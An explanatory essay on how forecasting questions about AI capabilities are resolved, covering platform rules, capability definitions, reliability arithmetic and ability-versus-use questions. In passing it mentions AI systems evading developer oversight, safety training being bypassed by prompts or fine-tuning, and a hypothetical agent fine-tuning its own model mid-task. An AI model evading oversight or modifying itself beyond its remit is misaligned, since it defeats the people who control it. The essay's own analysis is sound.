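# Resolving Forecasting Questions About AI Capabilities: Ability and Observed Action

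## How a forecast about an AI system is settled

A forecasting question asks people to put a probability on an event, or to estimate a date or a number, before anyone knows the answer. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish such questions about elections, epidemics and prices. Many now concern artificial intelligence, such as whether a system will pass a certain exam or write a certain kind of program by a certain day. When that day comes, someone has to rule on the outcome. The ruling is the question's *resolution*, whoever makes it is the *resolver*, and the written conditions they apply are the *resolution criteria*.

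Most forecasting questions are about events. To decide whether oil rose above $140 a barrel, for example, a resolver looks up the price. A question about what an AI system is *able* to do is harder to resolve, because the record mostly shows what systems have done, and a system may be able to do much that nobody has yet asked it to do.

### Prices, rules and rulings on four platforms

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where participants buy and sell shares in outcomes, and a share in the correct outcome pays a fixed sum. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus users instead enter probabilities, which the platform scores once the outcome is known.

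On Polymarket, a share costs between nothing and $1, so a price of 37 cents is read as a 37 percent chance. The site displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those offers are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37, though a new buyer would pay 40. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old if few people are trading. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80, 60 and 20 percent, the median is 60, and it would still be 60 if the lowest forecast dropped to 1 percent.

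Both numbers are forecasts of the resolver's ruling. A trader who bet on Yes gets paid if the resolver rules Yes, whatever actually happened, so a careful trader considers how the resolver tends to rule as well as the technology.

Suppose someone posts the question "Will an AI system be able to translate a two-million-line program from COBOL into Java by December 31, 2028?" (COBOL is an old programming language that some banks and insurers still depend on.) The title is the part most people read, but it settles very little. Polymarket tells traders that the title describes the question but the rules define how it resolves. Kalshi's *Rules Summary* similarly warns that the short summary on each market's page leaves out part of the full rules. On Metaculus, the resolution criteria override the background text when they conflict.

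The criteria therefore have to specify details such as whether the Java version must pass all of the old program's tests, how many corrections a human may make, and whose report counts. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask writers to define their terms, think through edge cases and provide a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing. Long details can go into the fine print. Writers also need to be careful with dates, because the close date, after which nobody can change a forecast, may fall well before the deadline that the criteria set for the event, and the "resolution date" on a Metaculus page is often only a guess at when the answer will be known.

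Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough to deserve the effort. Nobody can test a system on two million lines of COBOL in that time, so in practice the resolver of such a question relies on other people's tests. If nobody has run one, the resolver has no results to consult.

Platforms differ in who decides how a question resolves. On Metaculus, administrators decide, except for a few important questions assigned to a named person or panel. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question decides, and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. Kalshi resolves its own markets, using the contract's terms and data from a source named in the contract, according to its *Market Outcomes*. Polymarket resolves most of its markets through a procedure open to anyone. A proposer names the winning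 outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody posts a matching bond to dispute the proposal within two hours, it stands. A dispute opens a second round, and a dispute in that round leads to a vote among holders of the crypto token UMA.

Sometimes no fair ruling is possible and the platform cancels the question, which is called *annulment*. Metaculus labels such a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. For example, contradictory reports about whether the Java program worked would suggest Ambiguous, while a flawless translation into an offshoot of Java that the criteria didn't address would suggest Annulled. Nobody receives a score in either case. Manifold's moderators can mark a market N/A, which returns the stakes and takes back any profit traders had already made by selling. Polymarket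 has a 50-50 outcome, which Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* reserves for markets that nobody can resolve objectively, so it isn't a compromise for traders who disagree. The terms of one Kalshi sports contract provide for payment at the "last fair price" if the organizers cancel a whole season.

### Four claims about one task

Even when a question has a good source and a firm deadline, "able to translate" can mean at least four things: that an AI system has done it once, that systems do it when tested, that a system would do it if someone tried, or that systems do it routinely. A hypothetical history shows how much these claims can differ.

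In March 2028 a laboratory announces that its model has translated a two-million-line insurance program, and outside engineers confirm that the Java version works. In June a university gives the same model ten programs of that size. It translates three, short of the eight out of ten that this example uses as the pass mark. A stronger model comes out in September and translates 19 of 20 programs a quarter as long, but a full-size run is expensive and nobody pays for one that year. In February 2029 the university repeats its ten-program test on the unchanged September model, which translates nine. Banks are slow to adopt the technology, and AI does not do most such work until 2031.

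| Claim | What decides it | Answer on December 31, 2028 | When it became true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has been done once | One confirmed translation | Yes | March 2028 |
| It is done when tested | A published test with at least eight of ten correct | No | February 2029 |
| It would be done if someone tried | The score the best model would get if someone ran that test | Yes, but nobody can yet show it | September 2028 |
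| It is done routinely | AI does most such translations in ordinary business | No | 2031 |

On the deadline, two claims are true and two are false, and a "when" question would have four different answers. Even a forecaster who foresaw every event in this history would not know how to answer the question as originally worded.

Metaculus recommends checking whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively if the criteria were met, a test that comes from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Three of the claims pass easily, because the clairvoyant only has to look at what happened. The claim about what would happen if someone tried is harder, because on the deadline it concerns a run that never took place. The clairvoyant has to look ahead to the February run and infer that the same model could have passed the same test in December. If the developer had deleted the model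 in January, there would have been no February run to look at. This is nevertheless the claim people usually mean by a *capability*, which is what a system would reliably achieve under stated conditions if it were set to the task and tried. From September to February the capability was *latent*, meaning that the system had it but nobody had seen it used.

Evidence that arrives after the deadline can make even simple events hard to settle. Polymarket ran a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. The original rule, as quoted in Galaxy (2026), depended only on whether the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline. On June 1 Polymarket added a note that confirmation outside the time frame did not qualify, and about 98.6 percent of the voting power then went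 to No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A resolver who treated the COBOL question the same way would rule No even though, by February, everyone could date the capability to September. A writer who wants the other result has to state in the criteria that later evidence about an earlier date counts.

### What an action proves

A recorded success proves a capability only after the resolver has ruled out luck, outside help and contamination. The March translation seemed to prove that the model could do the job, but the June test showed that it could not do it reliably, if at all.

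Luck here comes from many attempts and selective reporting, and has little to do with guessing, since nobody gets two million lines right by accident. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 percent of full-size programs and 60 teams each try one. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The successful teams issue a press release, most of the others report nothing, and the claim "it has been done once" is true even though the model fails 19 times in 20.

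If an engineer repairs 400 files by hand, that is clearly outside help, and the result shows what the model and the engineer can do together. It is less clear whether software counts as outside help. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks on its own work. A model that gets almost nothing right in one pass may finish the job inside a scaffold that compiles each file and returns the errors to the model. Whether the scaffold is outside help or part of the system depends on how the question's criteria define the system, and many questions don't define it.

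*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or input. If a Java version of the insurance program was already public, the model may have reproduced that version from memory instead of translating the program.

Once those three explanations are ruled out, the inference is safe, at least for that system on that kind of task under those conditions. The reverse inference is not safe, because a system can have a capability and never use it if the run costs too much, the law forbids it, or nobody thinks to ask. Capable systems also do not necessarily act unprompted. *Propensity* is how likely a system is to do something unprompted in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it could. A coding agent asked to fix one bug in a COBOL program may be quite able to rewrite the whole program in Java, yet almost never start doing so unasked.

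When a question requires a passed test, its market price can understate the chance that AI will have the capability. If a forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that some system will have the capability by the deadline, and a 60 percent chance that someone will then run and publish a full-size test in time, a Yes share that pays $1 is worth about 42 cents to that forecaster (0.7 × 0.6), even if a capable system is sure to pass. Reading that price as the chance that AI will be *able* to do the job gives a figure 28 points below the forecaster's actual estimate.

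The difference between ability and observed action also affects how a question can fail. Metaculus warns about questions that lean toward No because the burden of proof is very high or the evidence is very hard to find. It accepts some of these if there is a clear route to each answer. It objects more strongly to questions with no clear route to No, which in practice end in Yes or are annulled. A question about recorded translations leans toward No, because a lack of records counts toward No. A question about what a system *would* do, with no test specified, has no clear route to No, because after any failure someone can reply that a better attempt would have worked.

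### The letter of a question and its intent

A market offered through the crypto wallet Solflare is titled "When will any company achieve AGI?" AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as smart as a person. Under its rules, the market resolves Yes if a company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. Claims of "AGI-like" or "AGI-level" systems do not qualify. Traders put the chance of such an announcement before 2031 at 73 percent.

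The question is well drafted in that a resolver could check it in well under 15 minutes. But its title is about a capability, while its rules depend on what a company says. A company that wanted to impress investors could use a generous definition and make the answer Yes with a press release. A company that had built such a system could leave the answer at No by choosing another word for it.

Readers quickly lose track of the difference between forecasts that AGI will be announced and forecasts that it will arrive. Under the headline "When Will We Reach AGI", Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of *announcing* AGI in the following year. The same paragraph said Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to *arrive* before or after 2036. The figures are for different questions, so subtracting one from the other would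 be meaningless.

A forecast is settled by the question's written criteria rather than by what everybody meant, because people may have meant different things. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them diligently and come away with different meanings, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts collected in the meantime will be less useful. People do mean different things by AI terms. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports a colleague's count of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise.

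Strictness also has drawbacks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the answer most people would give, because of what most of them agree is a technicality. The same commenter thought Manifold's average market was far too vague, but said many people would never bother to ask a question if every question had to meet Metaculus's standard.

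No platform resolves questions by their literal wording alone. Metaculus aims at a "reasonable interpretation" of the written text. Under Polymarket's policy, a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question, though the losing side in the bitcoin market thought one had. Intent matters mainly where the wording doesn't settle the answer, and by then people have staked money or scores on both readings. It is easier to deal with the problem when the question is written. Metaculus asks writers to make the title match the conditions, so the COBOL question should drop "be able to" if its criteria only count a published test. A more accurate title would be "Will an AI system pass a published test of translating two-million-line COBOL programs by December 31, 2028?"

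## Stating what it means for a system to be able to do something

When a question is about ability, "be able to" belongs in the title, and the question writer has to define it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, develops the definition used so far, that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition for testing AI systems. The main difficulty is defining "reliably" and "tried" for a machine.

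### Why one success or one failure settles so little

Harding and Sharadin start from a crude test, in which an evaluator gives a model one problem under one set of conditions and infers from the result whether it has the ability. A success on this test may be luck. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every piece of its output at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a flawless Java program, but nobody would say that it can write Java. A model therefore has to succeed across a range of problems to count as having an ability. Harding and Sharadin don't set a required success rate, because it depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, a single success on any problem may be enough to cause concern.

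A failure can mislead too. Harding and Sharadin's recurring example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill even when distraction or poor light causes him to make mistakes. Similarly, adding worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step to a prompt can raise a language model's score without changing its internals. So perhaps a model can do X if there are *some* conditions under which it does X reliably. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers already use the word in this sense.

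They find it too generous, because a model can get the right answers without doing the task. Kevin might have seen every vase before and memorized the labels. Or he might be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but researchers found that it relied on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its results fell when they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. The definition includes the word "tried" to exclude such cases.

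### What "trying" means for a language model

A model can do X if there is at least one set of conditions under which, across problems, its output reliably succeeds at X when that output is best explained as directed at doing X. This doesn't require the model to have a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioral test: the output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter.

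Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt also contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model isn't adding. If the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance, but a harmless rewording will probably produce a different number. A model that answers 56, still answers 56 when the question is reworded, and gives a different number when the sum changes is trying to add but getting it wrong.

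The same idea helps detect contamination. In the COBOL example, a tester who suspects that a model is reproducing a published Java version can change one business rule in the COBOL program, such as the age at which a premium goes up. If the translation still contains the original age, the model was recalling the published version rather than translating.

Harding and Sharadin build a full evaluation around this test. The evaluator runs many problems under several sets of conditions, excludes the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If that rate is high enough under any set of conditions, the model has the capability. The evaluator must choose the test for trying in advance, because otherwise they could easily dismiss every failure as a lack of effort. Excluding outputs can also leave too little evidence. A model that refuses 95 problems out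 of 100 and solves the other five has a perfect success rate based on only five attempts, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

They admit that the test doesn't always work. In ordinary translation, for example, almost any change to a text matters to the task, so there is little that can be changed harmlessly. The test is easier to apply when translating COBOL to Java, since deleting a comment from the COBOL should have no effect on what the Java program does. More than one explanation can also fit the same behavior, and deciding between them may mean examining the computation inside the model.

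### What counts as the model, and what counts as the test

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters. Together these form a function that takes a list of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and scores every token that might come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into tokens, the method of choosing the next token from the scores, the prompt, any tools, and the filters a company adds to its product.

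They describe this boundary as largely a convention. Their guideline is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model, but a very complex scaffold is better regarded as creating a new model. They also count a fine-tuned model, one that has had a further round of training, as a different model. The writer of a forecasting question can draw the boundary elsewhere but has to specify it. If a question names a model and a company later releases a fine-tuned version, the resolver needs to know whether that version qualifies.

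Whether a system has a capability can depend on whether its content filter counts as part of the system. If a filter catches every harmful answer before a user sees it, the model still has the capability to produce those answers, on Harding and Sharadin's account, but the product as a whole does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve, but isn't in a position to serve now. Asking whether a model can do something is usually a question about general ability, while asking whether a customer can get it to do that today is about specific ability.

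No test measures an ability directly, so an evaluator picks some problems and a standard of success to stand in for it. This is easy for adding two-digit numbers, where the problems are pairs of numbers and success is the right sum. For most abilities, the stand-in differs from the ability itself. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference that depends on assumptions about what it means to be capable at the task. For example, translating COBOL programs of 500,000 lines shows that a model can translate programs of two million lines only if length makes little difference.

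*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to distrust average scores. The model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, but that number doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a given problem, even a very easy one. The design of a test can also make a system look weaker than it is. If a test bundles ten simple additions into one item and gives credit only when all ten are right, a system that gets 95 percent of additions right will pass about 60 percent of the items (0.95¹⁰), although the arithmetic is no harder.

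The standard of success can be too lenient or too strict. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test *sound* if everything that passes it meets the real goal, and *complete* if everything that meets the real goal passes. A test of COBOL translation is unsound if a translation that mishandles leap years passes, and incomplete if a correct one fails because it prints dates in a different format. Harding and Sharadin mention a real case of incompleteness. GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update, but the apparent decline came from a superficial change in how it formatted its code.

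### When the attempt is blocked, or changes the ability

Philosophers have argued about definitions of this kind since G. E. Moore put one forward in the early twentieth century. In the simplest version, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. One objection is that something may prevent the person from trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to small red candies. This person would take one if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose it, so in the ordinary sense they are unable to take one.

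The same would be true of a language model whose safety training was so effective that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The model writes fluently about everything else, so it would presumably succeed if it tried, and under the definition it therefore has the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede that this looks wrong, and that it would be more natural to say the training had removed the ability.

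They point out that some prompts get around real safety training and a little fine-tuning undoes it, so a real model keeps the capability but tries to use it less often. They suggest reporting how often it tries as a separate figure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports keeping capability and tendency separate, on the grounds that more capability always improves results, while too much or too little of a tendency can do harm.

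For the perfect case, Harding and Sharadin borrow an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, under which someone can do X if trying some action practically available to them would result in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which the amendment leaves unexplained. Harding and Sharadin can be more definite about language models, where they measure availability by the probability that the model will produce text that amounts to the action. A tester can estimate this probability, but someone still has to decide how high it must be for the action to count as available.

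Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss other responses to this problem. Michael Fara argues that nothing is disposed to react to a situation it can't be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Vetter and Jaster find this implausible, since the rubber is as bouncy as before. Kadri Vihvelin thinks that whether someone counts as able to do something depends on context. We might say that a woman in a coma is able to raise her arm but unable to try, or just that she is unable to raise it. Vetter and Jaster aren't satisfied with this either, as an account of what abilities are, but it is useful to a question writer, who can supply the context. The criteria can state whether a refusal counts as a failure, and whether testers may fine-tune a model to stop it refusing.

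An attempt can also change the ability. Vetter and Jaster describe a live wire with a safety device that cuts the power as soon as anyone touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it wouldn't conduct if someone touched it. A chatbot service could work the same way if its stronger model could answer questions about dangerous chemistry, but asking one caused the service to switch to a weaker model.

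The change can also go the other way, as when a device makes a dead wire live when it is touched. Suppose an agent doesn't know an old dialect of COBOL. Asked to translate a program written in it, the agent finds the manual, writes itself exercises and fine-tunes a copy of its model on them. It finishes the translation a week later. Could the agent translate the dialect before it started?

Philosophers who defend dispositional accounts reply that an ability depends on a thing's stable inner makeup rather than on what would happen if it tried at a given moment. Harding and Sharadin's convention has much the same effect. The stronger chatbot model keeps its capability because it succeeds in conditions without the rerouting. The fine-tuned copy counts as a new model, so the original never had the skill. But forecasters may not care about that distinction. Someone who wants to know when banks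 can get rid of their COBOL would probably count the agent as able from the start, with a week's delay. A question writer who agrees has to let systems train themselves during the test and set a time limit that includes the training.

More often, ordinary obstacles keep a system from showing what it can do. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and a gymnast can't do a handstand on a rocking boat. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a similar example from AI, the trouble language models had counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't count. Harding and Sharadin's definition handles this case well because it requires success under only one suitable set of conditions. A tester could put spaces between the letters and ask again.

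A definition of ability also has to address how often an attempt must succeed. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and lacks the ability to hit it. Yet Vetter and Jaster observe that we credit the sprinter Usain Bolt with the ability to run 100 meters at world-record pace, although nearly all his attempts fall short. Likewise, most people would say that an AI model can prove a famous theorem if it succeeds in one run out of a hundred, but nobody would say that it can book flights if it books the correct one that rarely. Jaster's definition requires success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of relevant situations, but a forecasting question needs to specify a number.

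### The blanks, and how one question filled them

A question writer has to specify each loose term in the definition, as a Manifold question about RE-Bench illustrates. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems from the evaluation organization METR, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 matches the starting code, 1 matches a solution by human experts, and the overall result is an average across the problems. In Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, traders predicted the highest score by the end of 2025, in bands from "below 0.8" to "1.6 or more".

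| Blank | What the writer has to settle | What the RE-Bench rules said |
|---|---|---|
| System | Bare model, model with scaffold, or finished product; whether fine-tuned or unreleased versions count | Any AI system that works within realistic deployment constraints |
| Task | The problems and the standard of success | The original seven tasks, on the benchmark's own scale |
| Conditions and tools | Prompts, software, internet access, sight of the score | Any tools or scaffold, without a systematic unfair advantage over the human experts |
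| Human help | Whether a person may correct, hint or choose | Nothing specific |
| Attempts | How many, and who picks the best | Several allowed; an automatic grader may pick |
| Reliability | How often the system must succeed | No requirement, since the best score counts |
| Cost and time | Money and hours per task | No more computing than a human's wages for the same work would buy; no limit in hours |
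| Date | When the system must exist, and when the evidence must appear | Best performance as of December 31, 2025; nothing on later tests of earlier systems |

Letting a grader choose the best of many outputs would normally overstate an AI's ability. Manifold didn't consider it a clear unfair advantage on RE-Bench, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The rules also provided for adjusting or disqualifying scores that contamination had substantially raised.

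The cost cap limits the number of attempts indirectly. If an expert needs eight hours at $100 an hour, the AI may use $800 of computing, which buys 40 attempts at $20 each or 160 at $5. As computing gets cheaper, the same model can make more attempts, so its best score may rise. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the leading result when the question was written came from 128 separate half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those attempts would fit under an $800 cap only if they cost $6.25 or less each. *From Grind to Grasp* includes a budget in its definition of a capability, which is the set of targets a system can reach within a given amount of work.

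Changing the time limit can reverse a comparison between AI and people. In *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025), the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. A question about whether AI "beats human experts" on these tasks would have had opposite answers at two hours and at 32. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) deals with this by stating a time budget of between eight and 32 hours.

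Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the final answer to the 2025 question was 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1 in the survey it came from. But the score came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. The rules quoted above didn't cover a partial test. If 1.13 is a plain average of the five tasks, an average of less than 0.675 or of 1.375 or more on the other two would have moved the answer out of Manifold's 1.0–1.2 band.

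Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* uses the same benchmark, RE-Bench, to settle a much bigger claim. As with the market on AGI announcements, the title is broader than the rules, since the answer depends on whether a score exceeds 1.27. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

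### What a 30 percent success rate amounts to

How a question resolves can depend entirely on how the blanks for attempts and reliability are filled in. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The question will then almost certainly resolve Yes if the criteria require only that an AI system has ever done the task.

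If the criteria require success in 80 percent of attempts, the same model will almost certainly fail. In ten attempts, it succeeds three times on average, and its chance of succeeding eight or more times is about 1 in 630.

A third kind of rule lets the system work in private for as long as its budget allows and then submit one final answer. The result depends on whether the model can recognize its own correct answers. If it makes ten attempts and picks one at random, it is right 30 percent of the time. If it can always tell a correct answer from a wrong one, it is right 97 percent of the time, enough to meet an 80 percent standard.

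Most checking falls somewhere in between. Suppose the model gets 30 percent of its attempts right, accepts every correct answer and 20 percent of its wrong ones, and submits the first answer it accepts. Each attempt then has a 30 percent chance of producing a correct answer that it accepts and a 14 percent chance (0.7 × 0.2) of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so its submission is right about 68 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent, it would have to accept only about 10 percent of its wrong answers. A COBOL translator can check its work well if it can run the old program's tests, but a long argument in prose is much harder for a model to check.

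The 97 percent figure is also correct only if the model has the same 30 percent chance of solving every problem. A model that always solves three problems out of ten and never solves the other seven has the same average, but it would still solve only three after ten attempts at each. Because the average can't show which kind of model was tested, resolving a question that allows repeated attempts requires results for each problem.

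Some question writers go to the other extreme. Manifold's *What will be the best score (5/5 reliability) on ZeroBench*, about a test of visual reasoning, requires five correct answers out of five. A model with a 30 percent chance of answering an item correctly would get all five right in about one of every 400 sets of five attempts, and a model with an 80 percent chance would do so about a third of the time. A more accurate model also isn't always more consistent. On one airline test for AI agents, Princeton's *Provider* dashboard gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash (71.8 percent against 59 percent) but a slightly lower consistency score (0.74 against 0.75).

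Small tests also add noise. A system with a true success rate of 80 percent has only a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least eight times out of ten, while a system with a true rate of 60 percent has a 17 percent chance. When a full run is expensive, as with COBOL, the writer may have to accept this noise.

### The COBOL question, rewritten

The original question asked only whether an AI system would "be able to translate" such a program by the end of 2028. With the blanks filled, it might read:

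> Will an AI system that exists on December 31, 2028 be able to translate at least eight of ten two-million-line COBOL programs into Java? This question resolves Yes if a test published by June 30, 2029 shows such a system doing so under the following conditions. The system is a model together with its scaffold, completed by December 31, 2028 and unchanged since. Fine-tuned and unreleased systems count. The organizers choose ten programs of 1.8 to 2.2 million lines from businesses or public bodies, none with a published Java version. A translation succeeds if it passes every check in a set that the organizers wrote and kept from the system. The system may use compilers, manuals and each program's original tests, but not the internet. A person may start the system and restart it after a hardware fault, but may not edit code, give hints or choose between outputs. The system may make any number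 of attempts and fine-tune itself during the run, but it must submit one translation per program, within 14 days and $100,000 of computing at list prices. Refusals and unfinished runs count as failures. Only the first full test of each system counts. If no qualifying test is published in time, the question resolves No.

In the hypothetical history of this task, neither the March translation nor the June test would be enough to resolve the question Yes. The September model's result in February 2029 would be enough if the university's test met these conditions. The rule about first tests exists because a developer who could repeat the test until the system passed would need less than 80 percent reliability.

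Under the last line of the criteria, the question still resolves No if nobody pays for the test. A question writer who finds that unacceptable needs a counterfactual clause, a rule about what a system could have done with a stated amount of effort, even though nobody tried.

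## Choosing between a question about ability and a question about use

The rewritten COBOL question is about ability, so it can resolve Yes even if no bank ever uses such a system. Someone planning for the jobs of COBOL programmers would learn more from a question about use, such as "In what year will AI do most translations of large COBOL programs?" In the hypothetical history of this task, the ability arrives in September 2028 and routine use in 2031. A question writer has to decide which of these events to ask about before filling in any details, because each requires different evidence.

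A forecasting question can be about when something becomes feasible (ability) or when it happens (use). These dates can be years apart because of cost alone. Suppose a question writer counts a job as automatable once a machine can outperform the median employee at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. If the employee costs $40 an hour, the job would count even if the machine cost $400,000 an hour. The date when this becomes possible may interest someone who follows the technology, but no employer would replace workers at that price.

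### Which decisions depend on which date

Safeguards against misuse have to be in place before the misuse happens, so decisions about them depend on what a model is able to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the AI developer's chief executive explained that its policy requires stricter safeguards once a model has certain capabilities. The next level at the time covered models that could guide an unskilled person through work on chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take, for example, a PhD in virology. Amodei estimated that such a model, without safeguards, would raise the number of people able to do this work from tens of thousands to tens of millions. A question about recorded attacks would resolve too late to help anyone decide on those safeguards. A question about recorded losses of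 control would also resolve too late, since developers need to know whether a system could evade their oversight before it does so.

AI affects jobs and markets through its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. An AI system that finds promising drugs, for instance, doesn't shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* applies similar reasoning to announcements of AGI. If a company declares that it has built AGI, businesses and policymakers have no particular reason to act on the news, because the effects depend on further inventions and on how quickly people adopt them. The first atomic bombs, by contrast,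 clearly worked and had immediate effects.

Both arguments have exceptions. A government that needs five years to change its training programs can't wait for layoffs, so it can also benefit from forecasts of ability. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of its effects. And sometimes people discover an ability only through wide use. Amodei said in the same interview that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. A writer can usually choose by asking how long the reader of the forecast needs to prepare. If the reader must finish preparing before anyone uses the ability, a question about use won't help.

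### Two traps, and what makes a good indicator

Use is easier to define than ability, but somebody has to measure it. No one keeps a register of COBOL translations, so the resolver would depend on a survey or on companies' own figures, which may arrive late or cover something slightly different. A test can resolve a question about ability, but the question writer has to specify all the test's conditions, and someone has to pay to run it.

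For both kinds of question, the answer can depend more on the threshold than on the technology. If a question asks when AI will be able to do 100 percent of jobs, a single odd occupation might delay its resolution by many years. Lowering the threshold to 99.999 percent could change the answer greatly, for reasons that don't matter to anyone asking the question.

A question can also resolve Yes for reasons unrelated to what the asker wanted to know. Someone who asks "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" is presumably interested in governments taking control of AI. But if the US government had nationalized General Motors to rescue its car business, the literal answer would have been Yes, because General Motors had a research division for self-driving cars. The COBOL question about use has a similar weakness. If banks replaced nearly all of their COBOL by hand and only three programs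 remained, AI could do "most translations" that year by translating two of them.

The opposite problem arises when nobody pursues the target. In the video game Angry Birds, players fire birds from a slingshot at flimsy buildings. One forecasting question was when a program with no hardcoded knowledge would play it better than any human. The answer depended mostly on whether a competent team with enough money would enter the annual contest for such programs, and less on the question's apparent subject, how well AI can reason about physics. The contest had attracted little interest, and results had even declined over the years. Similarly, the answer to a question about how quickly the best AI player of the game Dota 2 would learn in 2020 depended on whether OpenAI would decide to build a new one.

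Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, gave a general standard for avoiding both traps. Let E be the important event, including cases where it nearly happened, and let Y mean that the target in the question has been reached. The target is an *accurate indicator* if P(Y | E), the probability of reaching it when the event happens, and P(not Y | not E), the probability of missing it when the event doesn't happen, are both close to 1. The Angry Birds question has a low P(Y | E), since AI could become good at physical reasoning without anyone entering the contest. The nationalization question's P(not Y | not E) is too low, because the rescue of a car company could meet its target. Dafoe also warned about targets that developers can game and targets that attract research because they have become symbols.

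As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will be able to translate large COBOL programs by the deadline. If it can, there is a 60 percent chance that a published test will show it. If it can't, there is still a 5 percent chance of a misleading pass, perhaps because the test programs leaked. A Yes resolution would raise the forecaster's estimate that AI has the ability from 40 to 89 percent (0.24 / 0.27), and a No would lower it to 22 percent (0.16 / 0.73).

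Now suppose the question is instead whether banks will use AI for most of their translations by the same date, and that the chance of this is 10 percent if AI has the ability and zero otherwise. A Yes would prove that AI has the ability. A No, which is far more likely, would lower the estimated chance that AI has the ability only from 40 to 37.5 percent (0.36 / 0.96). Someone worried about what AI can do would learn almost nothing from a No, but it would still give someone planning for programmers' jobs the answer they wanted.

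### How far test scores are from results in practice

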